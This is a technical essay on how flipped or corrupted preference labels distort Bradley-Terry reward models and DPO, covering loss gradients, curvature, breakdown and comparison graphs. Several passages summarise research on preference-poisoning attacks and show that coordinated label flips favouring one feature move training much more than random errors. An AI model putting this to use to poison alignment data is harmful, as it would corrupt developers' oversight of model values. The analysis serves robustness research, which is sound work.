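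Wu describes much greater damage, with corrected ratings changing the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. The two figures probably measure different things. Argilla responded to the bug by replacing the overall score with GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and a new scoring rule can change the winner even in examples the bug did not affect. The smaller figure is still serious. It equals about 3% of the prompts, and because a terrible answer with a perfect score beats almost any other, the bug reversed obvious pairs, where errors should be very rare under the Bradley-Terry model. More scores from GPT-4 would not have fixed this, because the errors were only in how the scores were recorded.

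Some disputed labels in UltraFeedback reflect different priorities rather than errors. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that in versions of the dataset with a single winner per prompt, the label has to favour either helpfulness or safety whenever the more helpful answer is less safe. A developer who puts safety first may therefore consider a label flipped when another developer considers it correct.

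Annotators may also use AI to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that contractors hired to rate and critique ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Cox does not say that the fired contractors compared answers, so the story is not direct evidence about comparison labels.

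Annotators who compare responses are presumably also tempted to use a chatbot, and an agreement rate would be a bad way to detect this. Two annotators who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will usually get the same verdict, which raises their agreement but means their errors are no longer independent.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing outputs at random or purposely choosing the worst one. This does sound like a comparison task, in which purposely choosing the worst output would flip the label. However, this is a single anonymous account, with no indication of how common such behaviour is.

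### Why one label per pair is not enough

With a flip rate of ε, the expected share of labels favouring answer A over answer B is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(r(A) − r(B))

If 70% of the labels for a pair favour one response, the reward gap could be 0.85 with no flipped labels, or 1.6 with a flip rate of 20%. Even a million labels for this pair would not show which is true, because they would only make the 70% estimate more precise. A single label is too few to estimate the percentage.

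Comparing several answers to the same prompt can help reveal the flip rate. In the earlier example, a flip rate of 5% left odds of 9.8, 9.8 and 18 to 1, which do not multiply as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Assuming the model describes honest annotators correctly, the 5% can be calculated from those three odds. But this takes many labels on all three pairs, and preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out. The paper shows that a single comparison also cannot reveal how noisy the judgements on a prompt are, so its method has to pool information across prompts. Pooling works only to the extent that the network correctly identifies similar prompts.

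### What better records would add

Several labels per pair become much more useful when the dataset also records who gave each one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label the same pairs, each pair has one right answer, and their mistakes are independent. If q is each person's chance of being right, then for Ann and Ben

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q(Ann) − 1) × (2q(Ben) − 1)

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs. Ann could be right 90% of the time and Ben 80%, or both could be right about 85% of the time. A third annotator, Cara, agrees with Ann on 66% of pairs and with Ben on 62%. Doubling each of the three agreement rates and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2q(Ann) − 1)², where q(Ann) is the share of pairs Ann gets right. So we can work out, without knowing any correct answers, that Ann is right 90% of the time,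 Ben 80% and Cara 70%.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, describes the general result that error rates are identifiable if at least three annotators label enough of the same items. *InstanT* (2023) sets out a proof by Liu and colleagues that when error rates vary from item to item, two independent labels per item are too few, but three can be enough. The estimated error rates can be used in models that give each annotator a separate reliability. These estimates still treat honest uncertainty as error, and they cannot detect a mistake that all three annotators share. They also do not distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual taste.

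Showing the same person some pairs twice helps separate those explanations, since someone with unusual but settled taste will choose the same answer again. Reversing the order of the answers also exposes people who habitually click on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, did both after a substantial delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, so people can be quite consistent when the task suits them.

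*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that have to anticipate what people want, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant, which adds only about 1% to the work. It then gives more weight to participants whose answers are more stable. With ordinary comparisons, 20 repeats would identify only the worst annotators, because the consistency rate of somebody who repeats 16 of 20 choices is 80%, plus or minus about 18 percentage points. Weighting by stability also favours anyone who follows a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

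Checks with a known answer measure the error floor more directly. When one answer is plainly better, annotators have almost no real uncertainty, so almost every wrong choice is a flip. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other irregularities. Measuring a flip rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 checks across the whole group of annotators. That is practical for a large dataset, but the checks measure the flip rate only on obvious pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent ratings even among people who pass attention checks.

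Collecting three labels for every pair triples the cost or cuts the number of pairs to a third. If annotators are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time, and a vote of five 90%. But replacing the individual labels with the vote makes annotators look more consistent than they are. On a pair where 75% of labels favour one answer, a vote of three raises the fitted reward gap from 1.1 to 1.7. Keeping all three labels avoids this, and Jha recommends that datasets retain each annotator's labels. Two of the four datasets Jha examined could not be used for the comparison between groups, one because no two people had judged the same item and the other because it contained only aggregated scores.

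A compromise is to collect three labels for a random 5% of pairs, which adds 10% to the number of labels. Ghafouri and colleagues favour small repeated subsets like this, but say nobody yet knows how much checking is enough to improve the data meaningfully. A random subset works best against widespread errors, so an annotator who labels dishonestly only when an answer mentions a particular company could pass nearly every check.

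## What one wrong label does to the loss

Ordinary reward-model training includes no check on whether a label is plausible. How hard one comparison pushes on the weights depends on the slope of its logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)):

dℓ/dz = −exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z)) = −σ(−z)

The minus sign means that the loss falls as the reward gap z widens, so training widens it. The size of the slope, σ(−z), is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. It measures how surprising the label is and can be thought of as the label's pull.

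Suppose the model scores the better of two answers 5 points above the other. If the label is correct, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's is 5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to this gap has magnitude σ(−5), or about 0.007. The gradient is small because the model already predicts the label. If the label is flipped, the gap is −5 and the magnitude is σ(5), or about 0.993, which is about 148 times as large. In general, the ratio is exp(z), where z is the better answer's score minus the other's.

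| Lead of the better answer | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

This imbalance develops during training. A new reward model starts with gaps close to 0, where every label has a pull of about 0.5 and the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones because there are more of them. As the gaps widen, each correct label's pull shrinks while each flipped label's pull grows. In a group of similar pairs where 1 label in 149 is flipped, the gap stops growing at 5, because the flipped label's pull then equals the combined pull of the 148 correct ones.

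### A flip adds the gap to the loss

Flipping a label changes the sign of z. The new loss is log(1 + exp(z)), and taking a factor of exp(z) out of the bracket gives

ℓ(−z) = log(exp(z) × (exp(−z) + 1)) = z + log(1 + exp(−z)) = ℓ(z) + z

Flipping the label therefore adds exactly z, the reward gap, to the loss. The losses printed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* follow this pattern. The loss is 0.0486 at a gap of 3 and 3.0486 at −3, and it is 0.3133 at a gap of 1 and 1.3133 at −1.

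The same holds for any number of flips. The total loss on a corrupted dataset equals the total loss on the clean one plus the gaps of all the flipped pairs, each measured in the honest direction. Training on corrupted data is thus the same as training on clean data with a charge of one unit of loss for every point by which the model correctly separates a flipped pair. The charge never levels off, so a correct lead of 10 points on a flipped pair costs 10. (Label smoothing, a common regulariser, deliberately adds a fraction of this charge to every pair.)

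In a model that is linear in its features, the charge has a simple effect on the gradient. Take a reward that depends on only two features, an answer's length in hundreds of words and its number of factual errors. An annotator compares a 300-word answer that has no errors with a 500-word answer that has two, and should prefer the shorter one. The feature difference v, better answer minus worse, is (−2, −2). The gradient with respect to the weights is −σ(−z)v for a correct label and σ(z)v for a flipped one, so the flip changes it by

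σ(z)v + σ(−z)v = v

because the two probabilities add up to 1. The current weights have dropped out. The table shows this for a model that already penalises errors and for one that simply rewards length.

| Weights on length and errors | Gap | Gradient, correct label | Gradient, flipped label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 2 | (0.24, 0.24) | (−1.76, −1.76) | (−2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | −2 | (1.76, 1.76) | (−0.24, −0.24) | (−2, −2) |

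Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the flip pushes both weights up in either case. The annotator may have misjudged only the errors, but the flip also pushes the reward model towards favouring longer answers, because the label does not include the annotator's reason.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the corresponding result for DPO with a log-linear policy, a simplified language model in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for each prompt. In that setting, flipping a label shifts the gradient by β times v. The paper uses this result to study attacks, because flipping a set of labels shifts the gradient by the sum of their vectors, whatever the policy's current weights. Suppose each flip shifts the gradient by one unit, up or down, on a feature unrelated to quality. A hundred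 random flips typically leave a net shift of about 10 units, while a hundred flips that all favour the feature produce a shift of 100.

The length of v is also known before training starts, and it is the same whichever answer won. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this length to decide which comparisons to discard.

### What changes in a neural network

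The identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z holds for any reward model because it involves only the gap, but the shift that a flipped label adds to the gradient is not always constant. In a neural network, the gradient of each answer's reward with respect to the weights replaces the answer's features, and it changes as the weights change. Yang and colleagues show in the appendix to their attack paper that the shift is still exactly the difference between the two answers' gradients, but only at the current weights. The same flip can therefore move the weights in different directions early and late in training.

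This makes the effect of a flip much harder to predict. One has to calculate the gradient separately for each comparison and recalculate it as training proceeds. A neural network's loss can also have many local minima, so knowing the gradient at one point is not enough to predict where training will end. If the reward model is separate from the policy, the error then reaches the policy only through reinforcement learning.

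The linear analysis still partly holds for the last layer, which is linear in the network's representation of the answer (its internal activations). *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the size of this layer's gradient is exactly the prediction error times the distance between the two answers' representations. For the rest of the network, the paper derives only an upper bound of the same form, which assumes that answers with similar representations also have similar gradients. Its measurements agree with the bound: among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients were consistently larger when the representations were further apart.

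A pair the model ranks correctly can produce a larger gradient than one it ranks wrongly if the answers in the first pair are farther apart. Suppose two answers are 10 units apart and the model ranks them correctly by 2 points. The last layer's gradient has a size of 0.12 × 10, or 1.2. If two other answers are 1 unit apart and the model ranks them wrongly by 2 points, the size is only 0.88 × 1, or 0.88. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, Xie and colleagues found the shortest distances and the weakest gradients in the reasoning category, where a correct solution and a wrong one may differ in a single line.

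Xie and colleagues are concerned with correct labels that have too little effect on training, but the formula applies equally to wrong ones. A flipped label does more damage on a refusal paired with a full answer than on two nearly identical programs. Their remedy divides each comparison's loss by the distance between its two responses, relative to a running average, and it raised scores on the reasoning category by more than 5%. The remedy weakens flipped labels on pairs that look very different, but it strengthens them on pairs that look alike, where annotators probably make more mistakes. Xie and colleagues make their case for well-curated datasets, where this drawback matters less.

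### Why confident predictions move easily

How far the fitted rewards finally move depends on resistance as well as on the push. After a flip, the weights shift until the pulls of all the comparisons balance again. If the pulls change quickly as the gap changes, a small movement is enough. The rate at which they change is the curvature of the loss, and for one comparison it is

σ(z) × (1 − σ(z))

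The curvature of the loss for a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled winner. It is 0.25 when the reward gap between the two answers is 0, 0.10 when the gap is 2 and 0.0066 when the gap is 5. A group of comparisons on which the model is confident therefore has little curvature, so the reward must move further before those comparisons balance the effect of a flipped label. As a result, a flip changes the reward of an answer that nearly always wins more than that of an answer with an even record.

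For n similar pairs with a common gap z, a single flip reduces the gap by about

1 / (n × σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)))

With 1,000 pairs, one wrong label lowers the fitted reward gap by 0.004 when the gap is 0 and by 0.15 when it is 5. The second drop is 38 times as large, even though the fitted probability falls by the same 0.1 percentage points. This matters little for predicting which response annotators will choose, but a policy trained on the rewards responds to the size of the gaps.

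The sensitivity that Xu and Kankanhalli found when comparing two good answers through a bad one has the same source. In their example, when i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, the score gap between i and k changes about 101 times as fast as the probability that i beats k, because 1 / (0.99 × 0.01) is about 101. The model uses that gap to predict that i beats j about 67% of the time, and at 67% the probability changes 0.22 times as fast as the gap. Multiplying the two rates gives about 22, so a small change in the probability that i beats k changes the predicted probability that i beats j by about 22 times as much.

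With several features, curvature becomes a matrix, H, which adds up σ(z)(1 − σ(z))vvᵀ over all comparisons and so records how firmly the data hold the weights in each direction. Flipping one label changes the fitted weights by approximately

−H⁻¹v

The usual first-order estimate of a comparison's influence on the weights is the change in the gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature. By this estimate, removing a comparison changes the weights less than reversing its label, because removal only takes away that comparison's own gradient. The ratio of the two changes is the probability the model gives to the opposite label, so removing an unsurprising label does almost nothing, while removing a very surprising one changes the weights nearly as much as reversing it.

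In DPO, β affects both the gradient and the curvature of the loss. Yang and colleagues point out in their attack paper that a smaller β reduces each flipped label's effect on the gradient. But in a log-linear policy, the curvature falls with the square of β. Halving β halves a flip's effect on the gradient and cuts the curvature to a quarter, so each flip moves the policy's weights twice as far. A small β protects against flips only if something else limits how far the weights move, such as the penalty on large weight changes that Yang and colleagues include in their loss.

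Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used this kind of approximation to find the most influential votes in chatbot rankings, then refitted the rankings without them. In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to put GPT-4-0125-preview in first place. Both votes were upsets, in which the model lost to Vicuna-13b, ranked 22nd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, ranked 45th. The formula predicts that upsets like these have the most influence. Two votes could change the leader mostly because the contest for first place was so close. It is unclear whether the votes were mistakes, although GPT-5.1 favoured GPT-4-0125-preview's answer both times when Huang and colleagues used it to compare the responses.

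### Rare features and few companions

Each chatbot in that ranking had many votes to keep its score stable, but features of answers often have far fewer comparisons behind them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and only 20 of them pair an answer that includes a legal disclaimer with one that doesn't. The answers in those 20 pairs are otherwise equally good, and annotators split 10 to 10. Flipping one label against the disclaimer makes the split 9 to 11, which lowers the reward for a disclaimer by 0.20. If a feature differed between the answers in all 10,000 pairs, again with an even split, one flip would change its reward by 0.0004.

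The other 9,980 comparisons add nothing to the loss's curvature in the disclaimer direction, because their feature differences are zero there. Yet the reward model applies the new weight to every answer with a disclaimer, on any prompt. With β at 0.1, a fall of 0.20 in the reward divides the odds of such an answer by exp(2), or about 7.

An unusually large feature difference has a similar effect. If v is twice as long and H stays roughly the same, the flip moves the weights twice as far. It moves that pair's own gap four times as far, since the gap is the weights multiplied by v.

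A label is most influential when the feature is rare and the model is confident. If 19 of the 20 annotators had preferred the disclaimer, one more flip would lower its reward from 2.94 to 2.20. The first-order formula predicts a drop of 1.05, but the true drop is 0.75. Huang and colleagues note that such estimates become more accurate when corrected for leverage, which measures how strongly a comparison determines its own fit. The formula fails completely in the opposite direction, because correcting the single dissenting label would leave 20 votes to none and make the fitted reward infinite. The usual remedy, as Bishop (2006) explains in *Linear Models for Classification*, is to penalise large weights.

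### Milder than Thurstone's model

The Bradley-Terry model handles wrong labels better than its oldest rival, Thurstone's probit model. The probit curve has thinner tails than the logistic, and Bishop warns that this can make probit regression significantly more sensitive to outliers. The table gives the loss and gradient from a flipped label under each model, with the probit curve scaled to match the logistic at moderate reward gaps.

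| Lead of the better answer | Logistic loss | Probit loss | Logistic pull | Probit pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 3.6 |

When the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, the logistic loss grows in proportion to the gap between the scores, and the probit loss grows in proportion to the gap's square. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap therefore never exceeds 1 under the logistic, but it can grow without limit under the probit. The two losses behave similarly for most labels. They differ on labels that strongly contradict the model, and a disproportionate share of those labels are flipped.

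The ceiling of 1 means that a label can never push the weights by more than the length of its feature difference. Liu's *Robit Regression* (2002) still classes logistic regression as not robust, because the features can be arbitrarily large. By its measure, the influence of a contradictory observation grows linearly with distance under the logistic model and quadratically under the probit. This problem does not arise in Yang and colleagues' analysis, where no answer's feature vector is longer than 1 and so no difference is longer than 2. Language models also normalise their internal activations, which bounds distances in the last layer, but the gradients of the earlier layers have no such simple bound.

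Liu also describes a curve, based on the t-distribution, that stays within about 0.0006 of the logistic but has bounded influence in his sense. That difference is far too small to notice in ordinary preference data, so the choice of the logistic tail is largely a matter of convention, even though it determines how much the most surprising labels count.

A more serious criticism is that a label keeps its influence however implausible it is. Statisticians call an estimator redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero as it becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that DPO lacks this property. As a flipped label becomes more implausible, its influence approaches a constant above zero. The paper shows that four variants of DPO also lack the property, including some designed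 for noisy labels, and proposes a loss that has it. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (Hung, Jou and Huang, 2016) finds the same problem in ordinary logistic regression. It writes each observation's influence as a weight times its prediction error times the inverse curvature, and in the ordinary model that weight is always 1.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer's reward is 20 higher than the other's, a label preferring the lower-reward answer has a probability of about 2 in a billion. Anyone who saw such a label would assume that the annotator had clicked the wrong button. Yet the gradient of its loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of 1.00, compared with 0.99 for a label with a probability of 1%.

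The same pull is useful when the model is wrong and the label is right. If the model has learned to score confident but wrong proofs 5 points above correct ones, a correct label that contradicts it also has a pull of 0.993, which is how training fixes the error. A loss that gave less weight to implausible labels would also give less weight to this one, because the formula contains only the gap between the two rewards, which doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

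## What the fit converges to when some labels are wrong

The effect of a single flipped label shrinks as unflipped comparisons accumulate. But if a steady share of labels is flipped, the number of flips grows with the dataset. Unlimited data then removes the random scatter from the fitted rewards but leaves the error that the flips cause.

### The model closest to the recorded preferences

Pukdee and colleagues prove a theorem about where the fit ends up. For one pair of answers, let p be the share of recorded labels that favour the first answer, and let q be the share that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

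KL(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and it punishes confident misses heavily. If p is 0.7, a prediction of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.08 and a prediction of 0.99 has one of 0.78. The theorem states that, up to a positive scale factor on the second term,

expected loss = constant + average of KL(p, q) over the comparison distribution

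The proof groups the labels by pair. The average logistic loss for each pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which equals KL(p, q) plus a term that depends only on p. The rewards cannot change that term, so minimising the loss means finding the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the recorded shares.

This formula does not include the share that honest annotators would have produced. The fit matches the recorded labels, so it is only as accurate as they are.

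If some Bradley-Terry model matches every recorded share, the divergence falls to zero and how often annotators compared each pair doesn't affect the fit, provided the comparisons link all the answers. If no model matches, as happens even with a small rate of uniform flips, the fit is a compromise that gives more weight to frequently compared pairs. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic preferences that no Bradley-Terry model fits. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the learned rewards and those of the closest model fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for data that a Bradley-Terry model did fit.

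### Uniform flips on a single pair

If honest annotators prefer A to B with probability p, a flip rate of ε changes the recorded share to

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the same formula for direct preference optimization. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the majority:

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

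This is why the better answer keeps its majority at any flip rate below one half.

The size of the fitted gap is less reliable. However much better A is, its recorded share of wins cannot exceed 1 − ε, so the gap fitted to that pair alone cannot exceed log((1 − ε) / ε). If 10% of labels are flipped, this cap is log 9, or about 2.2.

| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, one third flipped |
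|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.69 |

Small reward gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε. Large gaps become almost indistinguishable from one another, so the gap between a good answer and a dangerous one can be nearly the same size as the gap between a good answer and a poor one.

Some errors that look lopsided have a uniform effect. Suppose annotators flip 20% of labels when the better answer is on the right and none when it is on the left. If the order on the screen is random, every pair has an average flip rate of 10%, and the fit is the same as under uniform 10% flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises this argument. The paper's motivating example is an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's,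 but the argument doesn't cover that case because the flips all fall on pairs in which the older model wrote the better answer. A reward model can therefore learn to reward GPT-4's style.

### The same number of flips in different places

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Honest annotators prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% and A to C 98%.

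At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one reward makes no difference. For a single pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted share minus the recorded share. Adding these slopes over all the pairs that include an answer gives a simple rule, which is that each answer's predicted wins must equal its recorded wins. Let x be the fitted gap between A and B, and y the gap between B and C. The conditions for A and C are

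σ(x) + σ(x + y) = share(A over B) + share(A over C)

σ(y) + σ(x + y) = share(B over C) + share(A over C)

In each case below, A beats B exactly as often as B beats C. The right-hand sides are then equal, so x and y are equal too. Calling this common step d leaves one equation:

σ(d) + σ(2d) = share(A over B) + share(A over C)

| Flipped labels | A over B | A over C | Sum | Step d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
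| None | 0.8808 | 0.9820 | 1.8628 | 2.00 |
| 10%, uniform | 0.8046 | 0.8856 | 1.6902 | 1.21 |
| 10%, all on A against C | 0.8808 | 0.6928 | 1.5736 | 0.91 |
| One third, uniform | 0.6269 | 0.6607 | 1.2876 | 0.40 |
| One third, all on A against C | 0.8808 | 0.0180 | 0.8988 | −0.14 |

When a third of all labels are flipped uniformly, the fitted step shrinks to a fifth of its true size, but the order stays correct. When the same number of flips are all on A against C, they reverse every label on that pair, and the fitted order becomes C, B, A. The fit then also misorders A against B and B against C, even though none of the labels on those pairs were flipped.

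Concentrated flips distort the fit more than uniform ones because each usually takes a win from A, the best answer, and gives it to C, the worst. A third of uniform flips fall on B against C and don't change A's record, and a few others turn A's genuine losses into wins. The order in this example reverses once about 90% of the labels on A against C are wrong, which is 30% of all labels, whereas uniform flips would have to affect more than 50% of all labels to reverse it.

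The fit in the last row is poor on every pair. It predicts that A beats B 47% of the time, when the recorded share is 88%, and that A beats C 43% of the time, when the recorded share is 2%. Comparing predicted with recorded shares would reveal the poor fit, but this requires many labels on the same pair, which preference datasets seldom have.

The outcome also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with C half as often as the other two pairs, flipping every label on A against C leaves a step of 0.28 in the right direction. If they compare A with C twice as often, the step is −0.50. Without the flips, the step would be 2 in both cases.

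Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general rule for such cases. When every pair is equally likely to be compared and each answer's reward can take any value, the fit ranks answers by their average share of wins against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. After the targeted flips, the average shares are 55% for C, 50% for B and 45% for A. The rule also explains why uniform flips kept the order, since they apply the same increasing function to every average share.

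The fit can reverse two answers even when most labels on every pair are correct. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example, and the same can happen with the three answers above. Suppose 40% of labels flip on each pair that includes A, and none flip on B against C. A still beats B 58% of the time and C 60% of the time. But B beats C 88% of the time, so B's average win rate is 65% and A's is 59%, and the fit scores B 0.19 above A.

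Xing attributes such a pattern to limited attention. If A's advantage is a subtle point that hurried annotators often miss, their choices on A's pairs move towards an even split, while B's superiority to C remains easy to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats an advantage that is hard to notice as a small one. Xing also analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena and found more circular preferences than chance would produce. This is good evidence that no single set of rewards fits the votes, but weak evidence that limited attention is the cause, because differences in taste can also produce circular preferences.

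### When uniform flips change the order

The Borda rule assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, but comparison frequencies in real datasets are far from equal. Suppose four answers are named after their true rewards, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only 6 with 0, 4 with 2, and 2 with 0. With 10% uniform flips, the fitted gap between 6 and 0 is 2.18, and each gap of 2 becomes 1.42. The two smaller gaps add up, so answer 4 ends up 2.83 above answer 0, while answer 6 is only 2.18 above it. The fit ranks the second-best answer first, although it orders every compared pair correctly and matches every recorded win share.

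The cap applies to each comparison separately, so a large difference shrinks more when measured by one direct comparison than through a series of comparisons between closer answers. This is another reason to compare answers of similar quality, as Sun and colleagues recommend.

A reward model that is too simple can also rank responses in the wrong order. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a theorem by Long and Servedio about linear models trained with convex losses such as the logistic. For any flip rate above zero, there is a dataset that some linear model classifies perfectly, but a linear model trained on it with labels flipped uniformly at that rate does no better than guessing.

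A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and honest annotators never choose the worse answer. The differences between the better and the worse answer are

- (1, 0) in a quarter of the pairs
- (0.05, 0.25) in another quarter
- (0.05, −0.05) in the remaining half

The first feature alone orders every pair correctly. With 10% uniform flips, however, the best-fitting weights are 2.92 and 3.54. These weights give the three gaps as 2.92, 1.03 and −0.03, and put half of the pairs in the wrong order.

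With 10% of labels flipped, the best gap for any pair taken alone is 2.2. The first feature would need a weight of 44 to produce that gap on pairs that differ by only 0.05. Pairs that differ by 1 would then have gaps of 44, and each flipped label among them would add 44 to the loss. Using the second feature adds much less loss, and it raises the gap on the second group by more than it lowers the gap on the third.

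Van Rooyen and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the model is flexible enough to represent the flipped probabilities, though it then needs more data. A large network trained end to end should therefore be much less exposed than a linear layer on frozen features. But no reward model is completely flexible, because its gaps must always be differences between two rewards, and that restriction alone caused the reversal among the four answers.

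### Why the rewards shrink instead of exploding

Statisticians judge an estimator's robustness partly by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make its result useless. In ordinary linear regression, one sufficiently extreme observation can make the coefficients arbitrarily large. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that in logistic regression, adding any fixed number of outliers to a dataset with a finite fit cannot push the coefficients beyond a certain bound. But it also proves that two well-placed outliers per explanatory variable can cause "implosion", bringing all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero, however large the dataset.

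An observation damages the fit when it has both a wrong label and extreme features. Croux and colleagues demonstrate this on 39 measurements of whether blood vessels in the skin constrict after a breath. The two slopes fitted to these data are 5.2 and 4.6. When they add one observation with the wrong outcome and move it further from the others, both slopes fall towards zero, and the share of correct classifications can drop to nearly 50%.

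The same thing happens with comparisons. Suppose 100 pairs differ by one unit of a feature, and the answer with more of it wins 88 times, so the feature's fitted weight is 2.0. Now add one comparison in which the answers differ by 50 units and the label favours the one with less. A weight of 2.0 would give a loss of 100 on that comparison alone, so the best weight falls to 0.02.

Chi and Scott (2018), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, show that shrinkage can also hide which features matter. They fitted a logistic regression with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones, using a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. After they added 5 or 10 outliers, the relevant coefficient was hard to distinguish from the noise. Flipped labels could similarly weaken a real preference until it disappears from a penalised reward model.

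Implosion is also hard to detect. Croux and colleagues note that when coefficients explode, their standard errors do too, which warns the developer. There is no such warning when coefficients shrink to zero. The developer would see modest gaps between rewards, which genuine uncertainty also produces.

The theorem allows outliers with unlimited features. In a reward model, the language model's normalised activations limit how far apart two answers can be in the last layer, so shrinkage requires a substantial share of flipped labels, as in the three-answer example, rather than a handful. The theorem also covers only added observations. Replacing existing ones can send the coefficients to infinity, because it can remove the last labels that disagree with the rest.

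The breakdown point also doesn't capture every failure. Croux and colleagues define breakdown by the length of the coefficient vector, so a vector that reverses direction but keeps its length has not broken down. The measure is even less informative if only explosion counts as breakdown, because an estimator that always returns zero then has a perfect breakdown point for logistic regression, as Davies and Gather (2005) point out in *Breakdown and Groups*. Neither definition counts the reversal from A, B, C to C, B, A as breakdown, although for a reward model it is worse than any amount of shrinkage.

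### Answers with few links to the rest

The number of flipped labels needed to move a reward depends on how the comparisons connect the answers. Suppose a dataset contains two groups of answers, with a million comparisons inside each group. Only ten comparisons link the groups, all between the same two answers, and the answer from the first group wins eight. The fitted gap between those two answers is log 4, or 1.39. Flipping four of the eight wins makes the split 4 to 6, which changes the gap to −0.41. Every reward in the first group falls by 1.8 relative to the second group, and the two million comparisons inside the groups do not reduce this shift.

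Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, make this precise by treating the comparisons as an electrical network. Each answer is a junction and each comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1. Ten wires side by side have a resistance of 0.1, and resistances along a chain add up. The effective resistance R between two answers is what one would measure between their junctions, taking every route into account. With n answers, the error in any fitted gap is at most of the order of

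√(R × log n) + (log n)² / λ

where λ, the spectral gap, measures how well connected the whole network is. The first term belongs to the particular pair, and the second is the same for all pairs.

For pairs where the first term dominates, Han and colleagues also obtain the variance of the fitted gap. This variance is again an effective resistance, but each comparison's conductance is now proportional to the curvature of its loss. A comparison between equally good answers has a resistance of 4, and one between answers 6 points apart has a resistance of about 400. An answer that annotators have compared only with much worse ones is therefore weakly linked even if it has many labels.

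These results describe random error in honest labels and treat each answer's reward as a separate unknown. For randomly chosen pairs, they require the average number of comparisons per answer to grow faster than (log n)². Reward modelling has only about one comparison per answer, so it has to link the answers through shared features instead.

Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that covers this case. For any two reward functions that the network could represent, they divide the average squared disagreement about the reward gaps in the training comparisons by the disagreement about the answers on which the reward model will be used. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can be almost the same on the training pairs and still rank the answers in use very differently. Only a few labels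 then distinguish the two functions, and the bound on the estimation error grows as 1 divided by the connectivity.

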